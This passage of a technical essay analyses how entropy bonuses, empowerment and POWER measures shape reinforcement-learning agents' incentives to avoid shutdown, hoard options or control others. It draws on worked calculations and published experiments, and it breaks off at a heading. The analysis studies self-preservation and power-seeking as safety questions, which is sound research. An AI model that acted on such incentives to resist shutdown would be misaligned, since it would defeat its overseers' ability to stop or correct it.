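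The second term rewards the agent for taking actions with unpredictable results. We write its weight as w instead of the paper's β because β already stands for the inverse temperature. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only smooth measure of occupancy that counts rarer transitions more and adds up over successive steps.

Most of the experiments use α = 1 and w = 0, which gives the entropy-regularised agent from the previous section with every reward set to zero. As Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note, the policy depends only on γ and the ratio of w to α, so the temperature again has no effect when w = 0.

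The main comparison agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. It also takes a random action with a fixed probability, which the researchers usually chose so that both agents lived equally long on average.

| Task | γ | What ends the agent's activity | The MOP agent | The agent with a survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms with food | 0.99 | Running out of energy | Visits all four rooms | Stays mostly near one food source |
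| Mouse and cat | 0.98 | Starving or meeting the cat | Circles an obstacle equally often in both directions | Circles clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time |
| Pole on a cart | 0.98 | Tilting past 36 degrees or hitting a border | Swings the pole from side to side | Keeps the pole nearly upright |
| Four-legged robot | 0.999 | Falling or rising too high | Walks, jumps and spins | Moves little |

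In the four-room task, the agent loses one unit of energy per step and can store up to 100. The MOP agent explored widely when it had plenty of energy, but headed almost directly for food when it was running low. An agent that moved at random died before it had seen much of the environment. The MOP agent sought food and survival, though its objective includes neither, because a dead agent has only one action and can therefore collect no more entropy.

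The experiments show that MOP agents and agents with a survival reward can survive equally long while behaving very differently. They don't show that MOP agents live longer, because the researchers matched the lifetimes. In the four-room task, the researchers could make 45 per cent of the survival-reward agent's actions random before it survived less well than the MOP agent. In the mouse task with a food gain of 15, the figure was 6 per cent.

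The cart-pole and pendulum results seem to conflict. A higher temperature made the pendulum stand more upright, but on the cart the entropy-seeking agent let the pole swing while the comparison agent kept it upright. Different rewards may explain this. The pendulum's reward encouraged behaviour that led towards failure, and the entropy bonus counteracted that effect. The comparison agent on the cart had no reason to do anything but stay safe, so rewarding it for varied actions could only make it take more risks. The pendulum tests also used each agent's most likely action, whereas the MOP agent sampled its actions. An entropy bonus can therefore make an agent more or less cautious, depending on what the agent would otherwise pursue.

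In the experiments with w above 0, the discount factor affected where the agent spent its time. In one version of the four-room task, every action in one room moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell. A higher w made the agent spend more time in this room, because random movement now earned it a bonus. A higher γ made the agent more far-sighted, so it gave up some immediate variety to stay alive. It spent less time in the room because it could not reliably reach food from a place where its actions had no predictable effect.

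### How the modeller defines death

The MOP agents avoid death because the modeller gives a dead agent only one action, so death has a value of zero. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that this is plausible only in toy models. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its environment breaks down, which increases entropy. Kiefer argues that death should therefore attract an entropy-maximising agent unless the model already separates the agent from its surroundings.

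This objection is strongest when w is above 0 and the agent values unpredictable states. With w = 0, only the agent's own choices count, and it seems natural that a dead agent makes none, but the modeller still has to decide which actions remain available after failure. In the cliff without a fence, an agent that had fallen kept all four actions, so the entropy bonus gave it no reason to avoid falling.

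The same change reverses the result in the two-branch example. Suppose every reward is zero, n = 3 and γ = 0.9, and we give L a second action that also does nothing. The agent can now collect a bonus of α log 2 on every step at L, while on the right it still collects α log 3 only once. Its probability of going left rises from 0.27 to 0.995, because it earns the bonus for randomising between the two actions even though neither has any effect. Whether an entropy bonus discourages shutdown therefore depends on how the designer represents shutdown.

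The agent's behaviour also depends on what the designer measures entropy against. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an agent whose objective penalises departures from a uniform choice among the available actions. Like Fudenberg and Strzalecki's choice-averse agent with κ = 1, it gains nothing from having additional actions that are equally good. Without rewards, it chose uniformly among the available actions in every state and soon died.

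### Later tests and contrary results

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the MOP agent to an environment it can only partly observe. Two food sources lie in opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, and the agent learns whether a source contains food only by going there. With w = 0, the MOP agent moved between the two sources, depending on its energy and its beliefs about where food was available.

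The comparison agents mostly stayed near one source. One used active inference, which combines a preference for certain states with a drive to reduce uncertainty. The other sought empowerment, meaning it tried to maximise its actions' influence on what it would later observe. The result supports the earlier finding that MOP agents behave more variably, but it is not an independent replication, because Moreno-Bote also worked on the original study. As before, death has a value of zero in the model.

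A preference for unpredictable states can also lead an agent to pass up useful information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example where the agent chooses between reading an unknown bit and taking an action with a random result. After either choice, it can only stay put. If α = w = 1, reading earns no bonus and the random action earns log 2, so the agent picks the random action with probability 2/3. Far-sightedness helps in the four-room task, but here the probability is the same at every γ between 0 and 1 because the agent has no later choices to protect.

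An entropy bonus may not reliably help agents reach the states they would benefit from. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) found in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that the bonus can make learning fail in control tasks that require precise actions, including tasks that algorithms without it can learn. This suggests a limit on how strongly open options attract entropy-seeking agents. On a narrow path with only one safe action per step, an agent that stays safe collects no bonus until it reaches the end, so it may prefer a place where it can act freely straight away, even if many options lie beyond the path.

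### From avoiding failure to controlling others

Failure in these simulations resembles shutdown in the theorems because it usually ends the agent's ability to choose. The experiments therefore support the prediction that an entropy bonus can produce self-preservation without any reward for it. But the larger worry about power-seeking is that agents will take resources from people or stop people from controlling them. Most of these environments contain nobody else, so the agent can't do either.

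In the four-room task, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that an agent with a small energy store visited the food often, while one with a large store could ignore it most of the time. The agent gathered energy only to keep acting, but energy had no other use, and the agent could not store more than a fixed amount. These results therefore don't show whether an entropy-seeking agent would keep accumulating a resource such as money, which continues to open up new actions.

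The mouse influences the cat, often drawing it around an obstacle and leaving the food unguarded. This gives the mouse access to the food but no lasting control over the cat, because the cat follows a fixed rule and the mouse has no way to restrain it. The behaviour can still look like strategic manipulation to an observer.

Only the experiment with a pet gives the agent such control. The agent can open or close a fence by going to a lever in one corner of a five-by-five grid. A closed fence confines the pet, which moves at random, but never blocks the agent. With w = 0, the lever gave the agent one more action to choose from, and the pet's freedom had no value to the agent. The fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. As w rose to 1, the agent left the fence open almost all the time.

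Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some of its own variety of action to let the pet roam. But the agent values the pet's unpredictability, not its welfare. If the pet always walked the same route, its movements would add no entropy, so the agent would gain nothing from letting them continue. A negative w, which the paper suggests as an approximation to empowerment, would reward the agent for making the pet more predictable, giving it a reason to keep the fence closed.

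## Does an entropy bonus count the same options as empowerment and power do?

An entropy bonus grows with the number of good actions an agent has, even if several of those actions have the same effect. POWER depends on how well the agent could do under many different goals, and empowerment depends on how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. All three are usually higher when an agent has more options, but they can rank two situations in opposite orders.

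### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Suppose an agent takes k actions and an observer then sees only the resulting state. The mutual information between the actions and the result measures how much the observer learns about which actions the agent took. It equals

entropy of the result − entropy of the result once the actions are known

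The first term is large if many results are possible, and the second is large if chance decides between them. A state's empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the k actions there could produce. Information theorists call this maximum a channel capacity, with the actions as the message and the later state as what the receiver gets. Kiefer describes empowerment as combining variety and control, since the agent needs both many possible outcomes and a reliable way to bring about each one.

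In a deterministic world, the actions determine the final state, so the second term is zero. The first term is highest when every reachable state is equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach in k steps, as *Empowerment* (2013) explains. In the two-branch example, one-step empowerment is log n at M and zero at L. At the start state, empowerment is log 2 over one step and log(n+1) over two. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that the capacity is also zero if every action leads to the same next state.

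An agent can have high empowerment without acting randomly, because empowerment depends on what its actions could achieve. It can therefore keep its options open indefinitely, whereas an entropy-regularised agent earns its bonus only by using them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw this difference in behaviour when they compared their entropy-seeking agent with one that moved towards states of high empowerment. In the four-room task, the empowerment-seeking agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. In the cart-pole task, it kept the pole near upright instead of letting it swing, because small forces have large effects in that unstable position.

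Causal entropic forces are a related idea from physics. In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed modelling intelligent behaviour as the result of a force that pushes a system towards states with more possible future paths. The force equals a temperature multiplied by the rate at which the entropy of those paths increases as the state changes. Unlike empowerment, this entropy includes variety that comes from chance. But Kiefer reports that if the agent acts only at the first time step, a generalised form of empowerment corresponds to a controlled version of causal entropic forcing.

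### Cases where the measures disagree

We can compare the three measures by changing what the actions at M do. The table uses α = 1, natural logarithms and, for POWER, independent uniform rewards. For comparison, L has an entropy bonus and empowerment of 0 and a POWER of 0.50.

| What happens at M | Largest entropy bonus | One-step empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions lead to three final states | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
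| Three actions lead to the same final state | 1.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Three actions each reach their own final state with probability 2/3, and each of the other two with probability 1/6 | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.625 |
| One action leads to one of three final states at random | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99 actions lead to 99 final states | 4.60 | 4.60 | 0.99 |

If all three actions lead to the same state, the choice between them doesn't matter for any goal. POWER is therefore no higher at M than at L, and empowerment is zero at both. But the entropy bonus is the same as if the actions led to three different states. With no rewards and γ = 0.9, the entropy-regularised agent goes right with probability 0.73 whether the actions lead to one state or three.

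Noise in the third row leaves the entropy bonus unchanged but halves M's advantage in POWER and reduces its empowerment by about four-fifths. Empowerment falls more sharply because an observer who sees the state can't be very sure which action the agent took, whereas POWER measures how well the agent can do, and an agent that gets its preferred state two times out of three can still do fairly well.

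The measures also grow at different rates. Increasing the number of final states from 99 to 9,999 doubles the entropy bonus and the empowerment but adds less than 0.01 to POWER, because when rewards range from 0 to 1, the best of 99 states usually has a reward close to 1 already. An agent that seeks empowerment or entropy therefore has much more reason to keep accumulating options than an agent that wants the best result for an unknown goal.

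*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which control over the environment doesn't help a person reach their goals. The person has four possible goals and three steps to reach one. A robot assistant chooses between two settings of the environment. In one, the person can operate a board of seven toggles but cannot reach any goal. In the other, the toggles are frozen but the person can reach whichever goal they want.

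With the board, the person can flip one of the seven toggles or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals available, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless board. An entropy bonus for the person's actions would not distinguish the two settings, provided that actions with no effect still count.

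A measure based on the four goals gives the sensible answer because those goals ignore the toggles. POWER would not necessarily give the same answer. If the modeller gave every pattern of toggles its own independent reward, the board would offer a lot of POWER too. Thorstad's Dreamland example raises the same problem with sheep instead of toggles.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. Every state offered eight actions with random effects on five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. Rankings by empowerment and by their goal-based measure had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. The test probably favoured agreement, because the environments contained nothing like the toggle board.

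Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove a more general connection in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. With finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a lower limit on how well an agent starting there can adapt to an unknown reward function, as long as the rewards come from a distribution that treats all directions alike. If the distribution favours some kinds of reward over others, a highly empowered state may offer no ability to adapt. With continuous states, empowerment can be arbitrarily high while the possible gain in reward is arbitrarily small. For example, an agent that could position an object to within a millionth of a millimetre would have very high empowerment, but few goals would depend on the extra precision.

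### Turner and colleagues' case against empowerment

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment gives the wrong answer in some environments where POWER gives the right one. They first object that the number of steps is arbitrary and doesn't depend on the agent's discount factor. If M is at the end of a ten-step corridor, the empowerment at the entrance is zero over ten steps and log n over eleven. POWER instead changes gradually with γ, as the earlier corridor calculation showed.

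They also describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. For example, an agent in a corridor between two rooms can enter either room, and the only action in a room leads back to the corridor. After an odd number of steps, the agent could be in either room, so the corridor's empowerment is log 2. After an even number, the agent must be in the corridor, so the empowerment is zero. The corridor's empowerment therefore does not converge as the horizon grows, whereas its POWER approaches 7/12.

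The last case concerns choices that combine. Suppose an agent picks one of two restaurants and then one of two hotels, where it stays for good. In the first town, each restaurant has a road only to its own hotel. In the second, the agent can reach either hotel from either restaurant. In both towns, the agent can reach two states after any given number of steps, so empowerment is log 2 in each. But only the second town always lets the agent have both its favourite restaurant and its favourite hotel, so POWER is higher there (0.67, compared with 0.62 in the first town, at γ = 0.5). The entropy bonus is also larger in the second town, because the agent has two free choices there and only one in the first.

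Later versions avoid some of these objections to the original definition. Ji and colleagues replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, where the process continues after each step with probability γ. The empowerment of M is then γ log n, since with probability 1−γ the process stops before the agent's choice has any effect. In the corridor between two rooms, the odd and even steps no longer cause a problem, and empowerment becomes γ/(1+γ) × log 2, which approaches half of log 2 as γ approaches 1.

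Random stopping doesn't help with the restaurants and hotels, because the observer still sees only one state. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring how much the actions reveal about the whole sequence of states. *The Journey is the Reward* (Binas, Ozair and Bengio, 2019) developed a method of this kind. It gives log 2 for the first town and log 4 for the second.

In their experiment, an agent had to convey a randomly chosen 8-bit code by pushing three objects around a small field. It sometimes brought the objects to the same arrangement for different codes, but the movements beforehand still distinguished the codes. The task required memory, because the final arrangement alone was not enough to recover the code. The agent needed a median of 9 steps per code, compared with 179 for an untrained baseline.

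These changes make empowerment more sensitive to time and to combinations of choices, but not to goals. The toggle board still has 9 bits of empowerment over whole trajectories, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this broader version in their example.

### One equation for entropy and empowerment

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, show exactly where an entropy bonus and empowerment differ. Their agent receives reward and a bonus for one-step empowerment, both discounted in the usual way. In the notation used here, it maximises

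expected total of γᵗ × [rₜ + α log(q/π)]

where π is the probability with which the agent chose its action, and q is the probability that an observer would assign to that action after seeing the states before and after it. The corresponding Bellman equation is

V(s) = α log Σ exp([R(s) + average of (α log q + γV(s′))]/α)

The sum is over actions and the average is over next states s′. The equation differs from the soft Bellman equation only in the term α log q, which penalizes leaving the observer unsure about the action. Because q depends on the policy and the best policy depends on q, the algorithm alternates between calculating q and calculating the policy. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the values converge to a unique solution.

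If every action leads with certainty to its own next state, the observer can always identify the action. Then q = 1, the penalty is zero, and the equation becomes the soft Bellman equation. If all actions lead to the same state, the observer learns nothing about which action was taken, so q = π and the bonus is zero. In any deterministic world, the average bonus equals α times the entropy of the next state. The agent therefore behaves as if it were choosing between next states, and extra actions with the same next state and reward add nothing to the value.

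Leibfried and colleagues obtain ordinary entropy regularisation as a special case by making q uniform over all actions. A uniform q subtracts α log m in a state with m actions. This works if every state has the same number of actions, because the subtracted term is then the same everywhere. If the number varies, the term removes the preference for having more actions, as in the relative-entropy objective discussed earlier.

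In a gridworld without rewards, Leibfried and colleagues' method assigned high values to states from which the agent could reach many others, and low values to corners and dead ends. They also tested two versions on simulated robots. Both could improve early learning, especially on pendulum tasks, but neither consistently outperformed soft actor-critic. They point out that a designer may give high rewards for reaching states with low empowerment, in which case the reward and empowerment parts of the objective conflict.

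### Duplicate actions

The ten paraphrases in Pitis's earlier example take probability from the one distinct reply, and they also make an entropy-regularised agent value the state more highly. At α = 1, the choice between eleven equally good replies adds log 11, or 2.40, to the state's value, while a choice between two distinct replies would add only log 2, or 0.69.

Leibfried and colleagues' equation would not correct this, because each paraphrase produces a different text and therefore a different next state. An observer can then tell which paraphrase the agent chose. Empowerment removes duplicates only when their results are identical, so for near-duplicates someone has to decide which differences matter.

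#### Grouping similar actions

The nested logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed in economics in the 1970s, builds that decision into the choice rule. As Pitis describes it, the modeller puts similar actions into groups. The agent chooses a group and then an action within it, using softmax both times. If a group has an internal inverse temperature β_g, its soft value is

V_g = (1/β_g) × log Σ exp(β_g Q)

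where the sum is over the actions in the group. The agent picks the group with probability proportional to exp(μV_g), where μ is the inverse temperature for choosing between groups.

If all the replies are equally good, the odds of choosing the group of ten paraphrases over the distinct reply are 10^(μ/β_g) to 1. When μ equals β_g, the model is ordinary softmax and the paraphrases together get 91 per cent of the probability. They get 76 per cent when μ is half of β_g, and 56 per cent when it is a tenth of β_g. As the ratio μ/β_g approaches zero, the group counts as a single option.

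The odds in the two-branch example have the same form. Without rewards, an entropy-regularised agent goes right with odds of n^γ to 1, as if the n final states on the right were a group with μ/β_g = γ. A low discount factor therefore reduces the effect of duplicates reached by a later choice. But it also reduces the effect of options that aren't duplicates, so it isn't a substitute for grouping options correctly.

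Another remedy is to measure entropy relative to a reference policy, the probabilities with which the agent would take each action if all were equally good. In Pitis's formula, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(βQ). If the reference policy gives 1/2 to the distinct reply and 1/20 to each paraphrase, and all the replies are equally good, the agent chooses the distinct reply half the time. But like the relative-entropy agent discussed earlier, this agent gains nothing from having more equally good options.

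#### Correcting for the number of actions

Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space*, object to the effect even when the actions are not duplicates. They argue that changing how an agent's actions are listed or measured should not change its policy. One of their examples is an undiscounted version of the two-branch problem with equal returns, where the agent goes left with probability 1/(n+1).

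In another example, an agent can leave a state or take one of n loops back to it, and every action costs 1. At α = 1 without discounting, it leaves with probability 1 − n/e, which is 0.26 for two loops. With three loops, the entropy bonus from continuing outweighs the cost, so the value of staying becomes infinite and the agent has no reason to leave, even though the third loop gives it no new ability.

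They solve this by dividing the temperature at each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there. The largest possible bonus is then α in every state with at least two actions. In the undiscounted two-branch problem with equal returns, the agent goes left with probability 1/3 whenever n is at least two. The agent still benefits from having a choice, but not from having more than two options.

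Mohammadpour and colleagues tested this in grids with two or more dimensions, where the agent received a reward of −1 per step until it reached the opposite corner. Each extra dimension added two actions. At γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 0.4, the uncorrected agent took extremely long to finish in more than six dimensions, while the corrected agent stayed fairly close to the shortest path. The correction also improved results on a drug-design task and in many, but not all, of the robot-control tasks they tried.

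The table compares how these methods change the two-branch example without rewards, for n of at least two.

| Method | Extra value of M from having n actions | Odds of going right | If all n actions lead to one final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy bonus | α log n | n^γ to 1 | Still n^γ to 1 |
| Entropy relative to a uniform policy | 0 | 1 to 1 | Still 1 to 1 |
| Temperature divided by log of the number of actions | α | 2^γ to 1 | Still 2^γ to 1 |
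| One-step empowerment in Leibfried and colleagues' equation | α log n | n^γ to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Only the last method distinguishes actions that do different things from actions that do the same thing. Correcting for the size of the action set prevents a long list of actions from dominating the agent's behaviour, but the agent still gets the full bonus for a choice between two useless actions. This matters most when the agent has been shut down.

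### Actions after shutdown

The experiments with a fallen agent at the bottom of a cliff showed that an entropy bonus may not discourage failure if the agent keeps its actions afterwards. The general argument is short. Suppose every state has the same m actions, including states where the agent is shut down and its actions do nothing. Without rewards, the agent can collect the maximum bonus of α log m at every step by choosing uniformly, wherever it is. Every state is then worth

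α log m / (1−γ)

and the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another. The survival incentive vanishes completely, at every temperature and every γ. The probability of going right in a two-branch environment is simply the share of actions in the start state that lead right.

Rewards can restore a reason to survive, but the bonus may work against it. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it is running and 0 after it shuts down. It has four actions, one of which keeps it running while the other three shut it down. We can solve the soft Bellman equation for α = 1 and γ = 0.9:

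| Actions after shutdown | Chance of staying on at each choice | Chance of still running after 10 choices |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9996 | 0.996 |
| Four, all ineffective | 0.58 | 0.004 |

A shut-down agent with four actions receives an entropy bonus of log 4, or about 1.39, at every step, which is more than the reward for running. To stay on, the agent would have to keep choosing the same action and give up most of that bonus. The two agents have the same goal and physical abilities, but this one soon shuts down, while the other nearly always avoids shutdown.

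Many training programs end the episode at failure and set all later value to zero, which has the same effect as leaving the agent with one action. Even this convention doesn't guarantee an incentive to survive, because the entropy of a choice can be negative when actions are continuous. Mohammadpour and colleagues observe that the maximum entropy for one action dimension is the logarithm of the width of its range. For a motor command between −5 and 5, the maximum is log 10, or 2.30. In units a thousand times larger, the same command lies between −0.005 and 0.005, and the maximum is log 0.01, or −4.61. Every step before the episode ends then has a negative bonus, so an agent without other rewards does best by ending the episode as soon as possible.

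Empowerment and POWER avoid these particular problems. A shut-down agent whose actions do nothing can reach only one state, so its empowerment is zero and its POWER is no higher than L's, however many actions the modeller lists. Kiefer also objects that a modeller who gives dead agents no choice of action is implicitly requiring control, a requirement that is explicit in empowerment.

### How POWER depends on representation

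POWER ignores duplicate actions because it depends only on what the best policy could achieve. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the measure unrealistic. For example, a person could in principle choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say they have the power to win.

In one example of the problem, an agent has an astronomical number of actions in every state. In the starting state, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, two final states are each reachable by only one action, and all the other actions lead to a third. The right has more POWER than the left because it has three final states instead of two, but an agent that learned by trial and error would almost certainly find only one of the three.

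Their alternative measure uses only the policies the agent knows how to find. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, its value at the start is 1/2 if the agent acts at random, 3/4 if the agent can reach the three easy endings, and 5/6 if the agent can reach all five. An agent with limited knowledge gains more power by this measure if it goes left. Without rewards, an entropy-regularised agent would have no preference between left and right, since it has the same number of actions on each side.

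A more serious difficulty concerns how the modeller describes states. Suppose every state has m actions, though actions after shutdown have no effect, and the modeller adds a record of all past actions to the state description. The world behaves as before, but pressing a useless button after shutdown now leads to a new state because the record is longer. Different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, so the environment becomes a tree in which every state has exactly m successors.

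If each of these states has its own independent reward from the same distribution, the agent can expect equally good futures from every state, so POWER is the same before and after shutdown. Empowerment also becomes equal everywhere, at k log m, because every sequence of k actions leads to a different state. The entropy bonus was already equal because every state has m actions. With a record of actions added, none of the three measures gives the agent an incentive to survive.

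Hardly anyone would want an agent to care which useless buttons it had pressed, so it is reasonable to assume that states differing only in their records share a reward. Under that assumption, shutdown again offers less POWER than a state with several distinct futures. But the assumption relies on a judgement about which goals are plausible, and we cannot derive that judgement from the structure of the environment.

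The right judgement is not always so clear. Take a sales chatbot whose state consists of everything it has written, including messages it produces after the customer has closed the window. If each possible text has an independent reward, losing the customer would not reduce the chatbot's POWER, because it can still produce as many different texts as before. If its goals concern sales, losing the customer matters a great deal. Whether the chatbot has a reason to keep the conversation going therefore depends on whether the modeller defines its goals over text or over what happens to the customer.

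## How do temperature and discount act together?

Most of the earlier examples changed either the temperature or the discount factor and held the other fixed. To vary both, consider a running agent with k + 1 actions. The first k actions keep it running and give no reward. The last shuts it down and gives an immediate reward D, after which the agent receives no further reward or entropy bonuses. The figures for this example are original calculations, not published results.

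An optimal agent shuts down at once for every γ below 1, because waiting a step would reduce the reward's value from D to γD. If an agent with this goal stays on, the cause must be its randomness or its entropy bonus.

### The temperature at which the agent stays on

Let V be the soft value of the running state. Shutting down is worth D and every other action is worth γV, so the soft Bellman equation gives

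V = α ln[k exp(γV/α) + exp(D/α)]

The agent shuts down with probability p = exp((D − V)/α) and continues with probability 1 − p = k exp(−(1−γ)V/α). The formula for p means that V = D − α ln p. Substituting this into the formula for 1 − p and taking logarithms gives

D(1−γ)/α = ln k − ln(1−p) + (1−γ) ln p

At p = 1/2, the agent is equally likely to shut down or continue at each step. This happens at the temperature

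α* = D(1−γ)/(ln k + γ ln 2)

With D = 10 and k = 4, α* is about 2.9 at γ = 0.5, 0.50 at γ = 0.9 and 0.048 at γ = 0.99. At any temperature above α*, the agent is more likely to continue than to shut down. An agent with γ = 0.99 may therefore stay on at a temperature of 0.05, even though the payment for shutting down is 200 times the temperature.

Much of this effect occurs even without the entropy bonus. A step-level softmax agent, which values continuing at γD, reaches even odds at a temperature of D(1−γ)/ln k, or 3.6, 0.72 and 0.072 at the same three discount factors. Both formulas contain the factor 1−γ because waiting a step lowers the value of shutting down by only D(1−γ). As γ rises, shutting down later becomes nearly as good as shutting down now, and even a little randomness can hide the difference.

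### What the bonus adds at higher temperatures

The two agents differ much more above the even-odds temperature. The table gives the probability of shutdown at each step, again with D = 10 and k = 4.

| Temperature α | Entropy-regularised, γ = 0.5 | Entropy-regularised, γ = 0.9 | Entropy-regularised, γ = 0.99 | Step-level, γ = 0.5 | Step-level, γ = 0.9 | Step-level, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
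| 0.1 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.018 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.000003 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Infinite | 0.056 | 0.000001 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The step-level agent shuts down with probability at least 0.2 at any temperature, because shutdown is the best of its five actions. The entropy-regularised agent's shutdown probability can fall below this. At infinite temperature, it is 0.2 for γ = 0, 0.056 for γ = 0.5, and about one in a million for γ = 0.9.

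To see where the one in a million comes from, write x for 1/p. At infinite temperature the payment no longer matters, and the soft Bellman equation becomes

x = kx^γ + 1

When x is large, we can ignore the 1, so p ≈ k^(−1/(1−γ)). With k = 4 and γ = 0.9, p is about 1 in 4¹⁰, or roughly one in a million. The agent's planning horizon is about ten steps, and 4¹⁰ is the number of ways to stay on for that long. The agent would therefore run for about a million steps on average.

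Massiani and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments where the agent may take only safe actions, the optimal policy approaches the entropy-only policy as the temperature rises. The bottom row shows this limit for the shutdown example. That row also describes the reward-free agents of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues when they maximize only the entropy of their actions.

The numbers depend heavily on k, the number of continuing actions, which all do the same thing. With only one continuing action, the infinite-temperature probability of shutdown is 0.38 at γ = 0.5, 0.16 at γ = 0.9 and 0.03 at γ = 0.99. The agent still has some reason to stay on, because being able to choose between continuing and stopping also earns an entropy bonus. But most of the extreme reluctance to shut down in the table comes from duplicate actions.

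An outcome-level softmax agent that draws from complete plans behaves similarly, but the plans need a maximum length, because otherwise there are infinitely many. With at most ten steps, there are about 1.4 million plans, and only one of them shuts down at the first step. At a very high temperature, the agent chooses that plan with a probability of less than one in a million.

### Single payments and steady rewards

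Raising γ makes the entropy-regularised agent stay on partly because it receives the entropy bonus at every step but the shutdown reward D only once. If the agent never shuts down and chooses among its k continuing actions with equal probability, its discounted bonuses total α ln k/(1−γ). This total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while D stays the same.

Suppose instead that shutdown pays 1 at every step forever, starting at once. Its value is then 1/(1−γ), which grows at the same rate as the bonuses, and the factor 1−γ cancels:

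α* = 1/(ln k + γ ln 2)

The even-odds temperature now barely changes with γ. The step-level agent's probability of shutdown doesn't change with γ, because the agent always loses exactly 1 by waiting a step.

In the two-branch example, far-sightedness has the opposite effect, because the agent collects the entropy bonus at M only once but the reward of its final state forever. If L gives a reward of 1 per step and every other state gives 0, the agent is equally likely to go left or right at a temperature of 1/[(1−γ) ln n], which rises with γ.

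| Example | Reward for giving up options | Entropy bonus for keeping them | Even odds at γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, k = 4 | 10, once | Every step | 2.9 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| Shutdown, k = 4 | 1 per step | Every step | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Two branches, n = 3 | 1 per step | Once | 1.8 | 9.1 | 91 |

Whether far-sightedness makes an entropy bonus more influential therefore depends on the problem. A higher γ favours whichever continues for longer, the reward or the entropy bonus. Far-sightedness adds more to the entropy bonus of an agent that can keep making free choices while it runs than to that of an agent with a single choice ahead of it.

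*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) tests a learning problem that resembles the shutdown example. An agent moves along a chain of five positions and loses 0.05 at every step until it reaches the right-hand end, where the episode stops, so it should finish as soon as possible. At the start of training, the agent acts almost uniformly, and the entropy of its choice is about ln 2, or 0.69. With a temperature of 0.2, the entropy bonus is about 0.14 per step, nearly three times the penalty for continuing.

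Soft actor-critic with this fixed temperature made hardly any progress, because the agent preferred not to finish. The agent prefers to finish when the bonus is below 0.05 per step, which requires a temperature below about 0.07 if the policy is nearly uniform. This threshold doesn't depend on γ, because the agent receives both the penalty and the bonus at every step. When the algorithm could lower the temperature during training, the agent eventually learned to finish every time, but it took longer than agents without this problem.

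The effect also appeared in a harder task, where a two-legged robot earns reward for walking forward and the episode ends if it falls. During training, one agent learned to do the splits and stay there, which prolonged the episode and earned it more entropy bonuses. The behaviour lasted well after the temperature had fallen because the agent needed time to unlearn it.

Yu and colleagues then removed the terminal state from the chain, so the agent kept collecting bonuses at the right-hand end. The reluctance to finish disappeared, as the earlier calculations for shut-down agents with useless actions would predict.

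They also tested a version of soft actor-critic that keeps the agent's choices random but leaves the entropy bonus out of its estimates of future value. It learned the chain quickly and matched or beat the standard algorithm on most of the other tasks. In the shutdown example, such an agent resembles the planner that expects its own mistakes. At α = 1 and γ = 0.9, it shuts down with probability 0.56 at each step, compared with 0.40 for the step-level agent and 0.018 for the entropy-regularised agent. All three choose by softmax at the same temperature, so the difference comes entirely from how they value the future.

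### Only the ratio of reward to temperature matters

As with any softmax choice, behaviour in the shutdown example depends on the payment and the temperature only through their ratio, D/α. Pitis concludes that an observer can learn only the product of the inverse temperature and the reward scale from an agent's choices. Pitis also concludes that a designer who searches over both settings wastes effort, because every combination with the same product gives the same policy.

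The discount factor can be just as hard to separate from the temperature. In the shutdown example, the step-level agent's behaviour depends only on D(1−γ)/α, so a far-sighted agent at a low temperature can behave exactly like a short-sighted one at a high temperature. When this ratio is 1, the step-level agent shuts down with probability 0.40 whatever γ is. At the same ratio, the entropy-regularised agent shuts down with probability 0.26 at γ = 0.5, 0.018 at γ = 0.9 and less than 10⁻¹⁶ at γ = 0.99. Its discount factor has a separate effect because it also determines how many future bonuses the agent would lose by shutting down.

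#### When an algorithm sets the temperature

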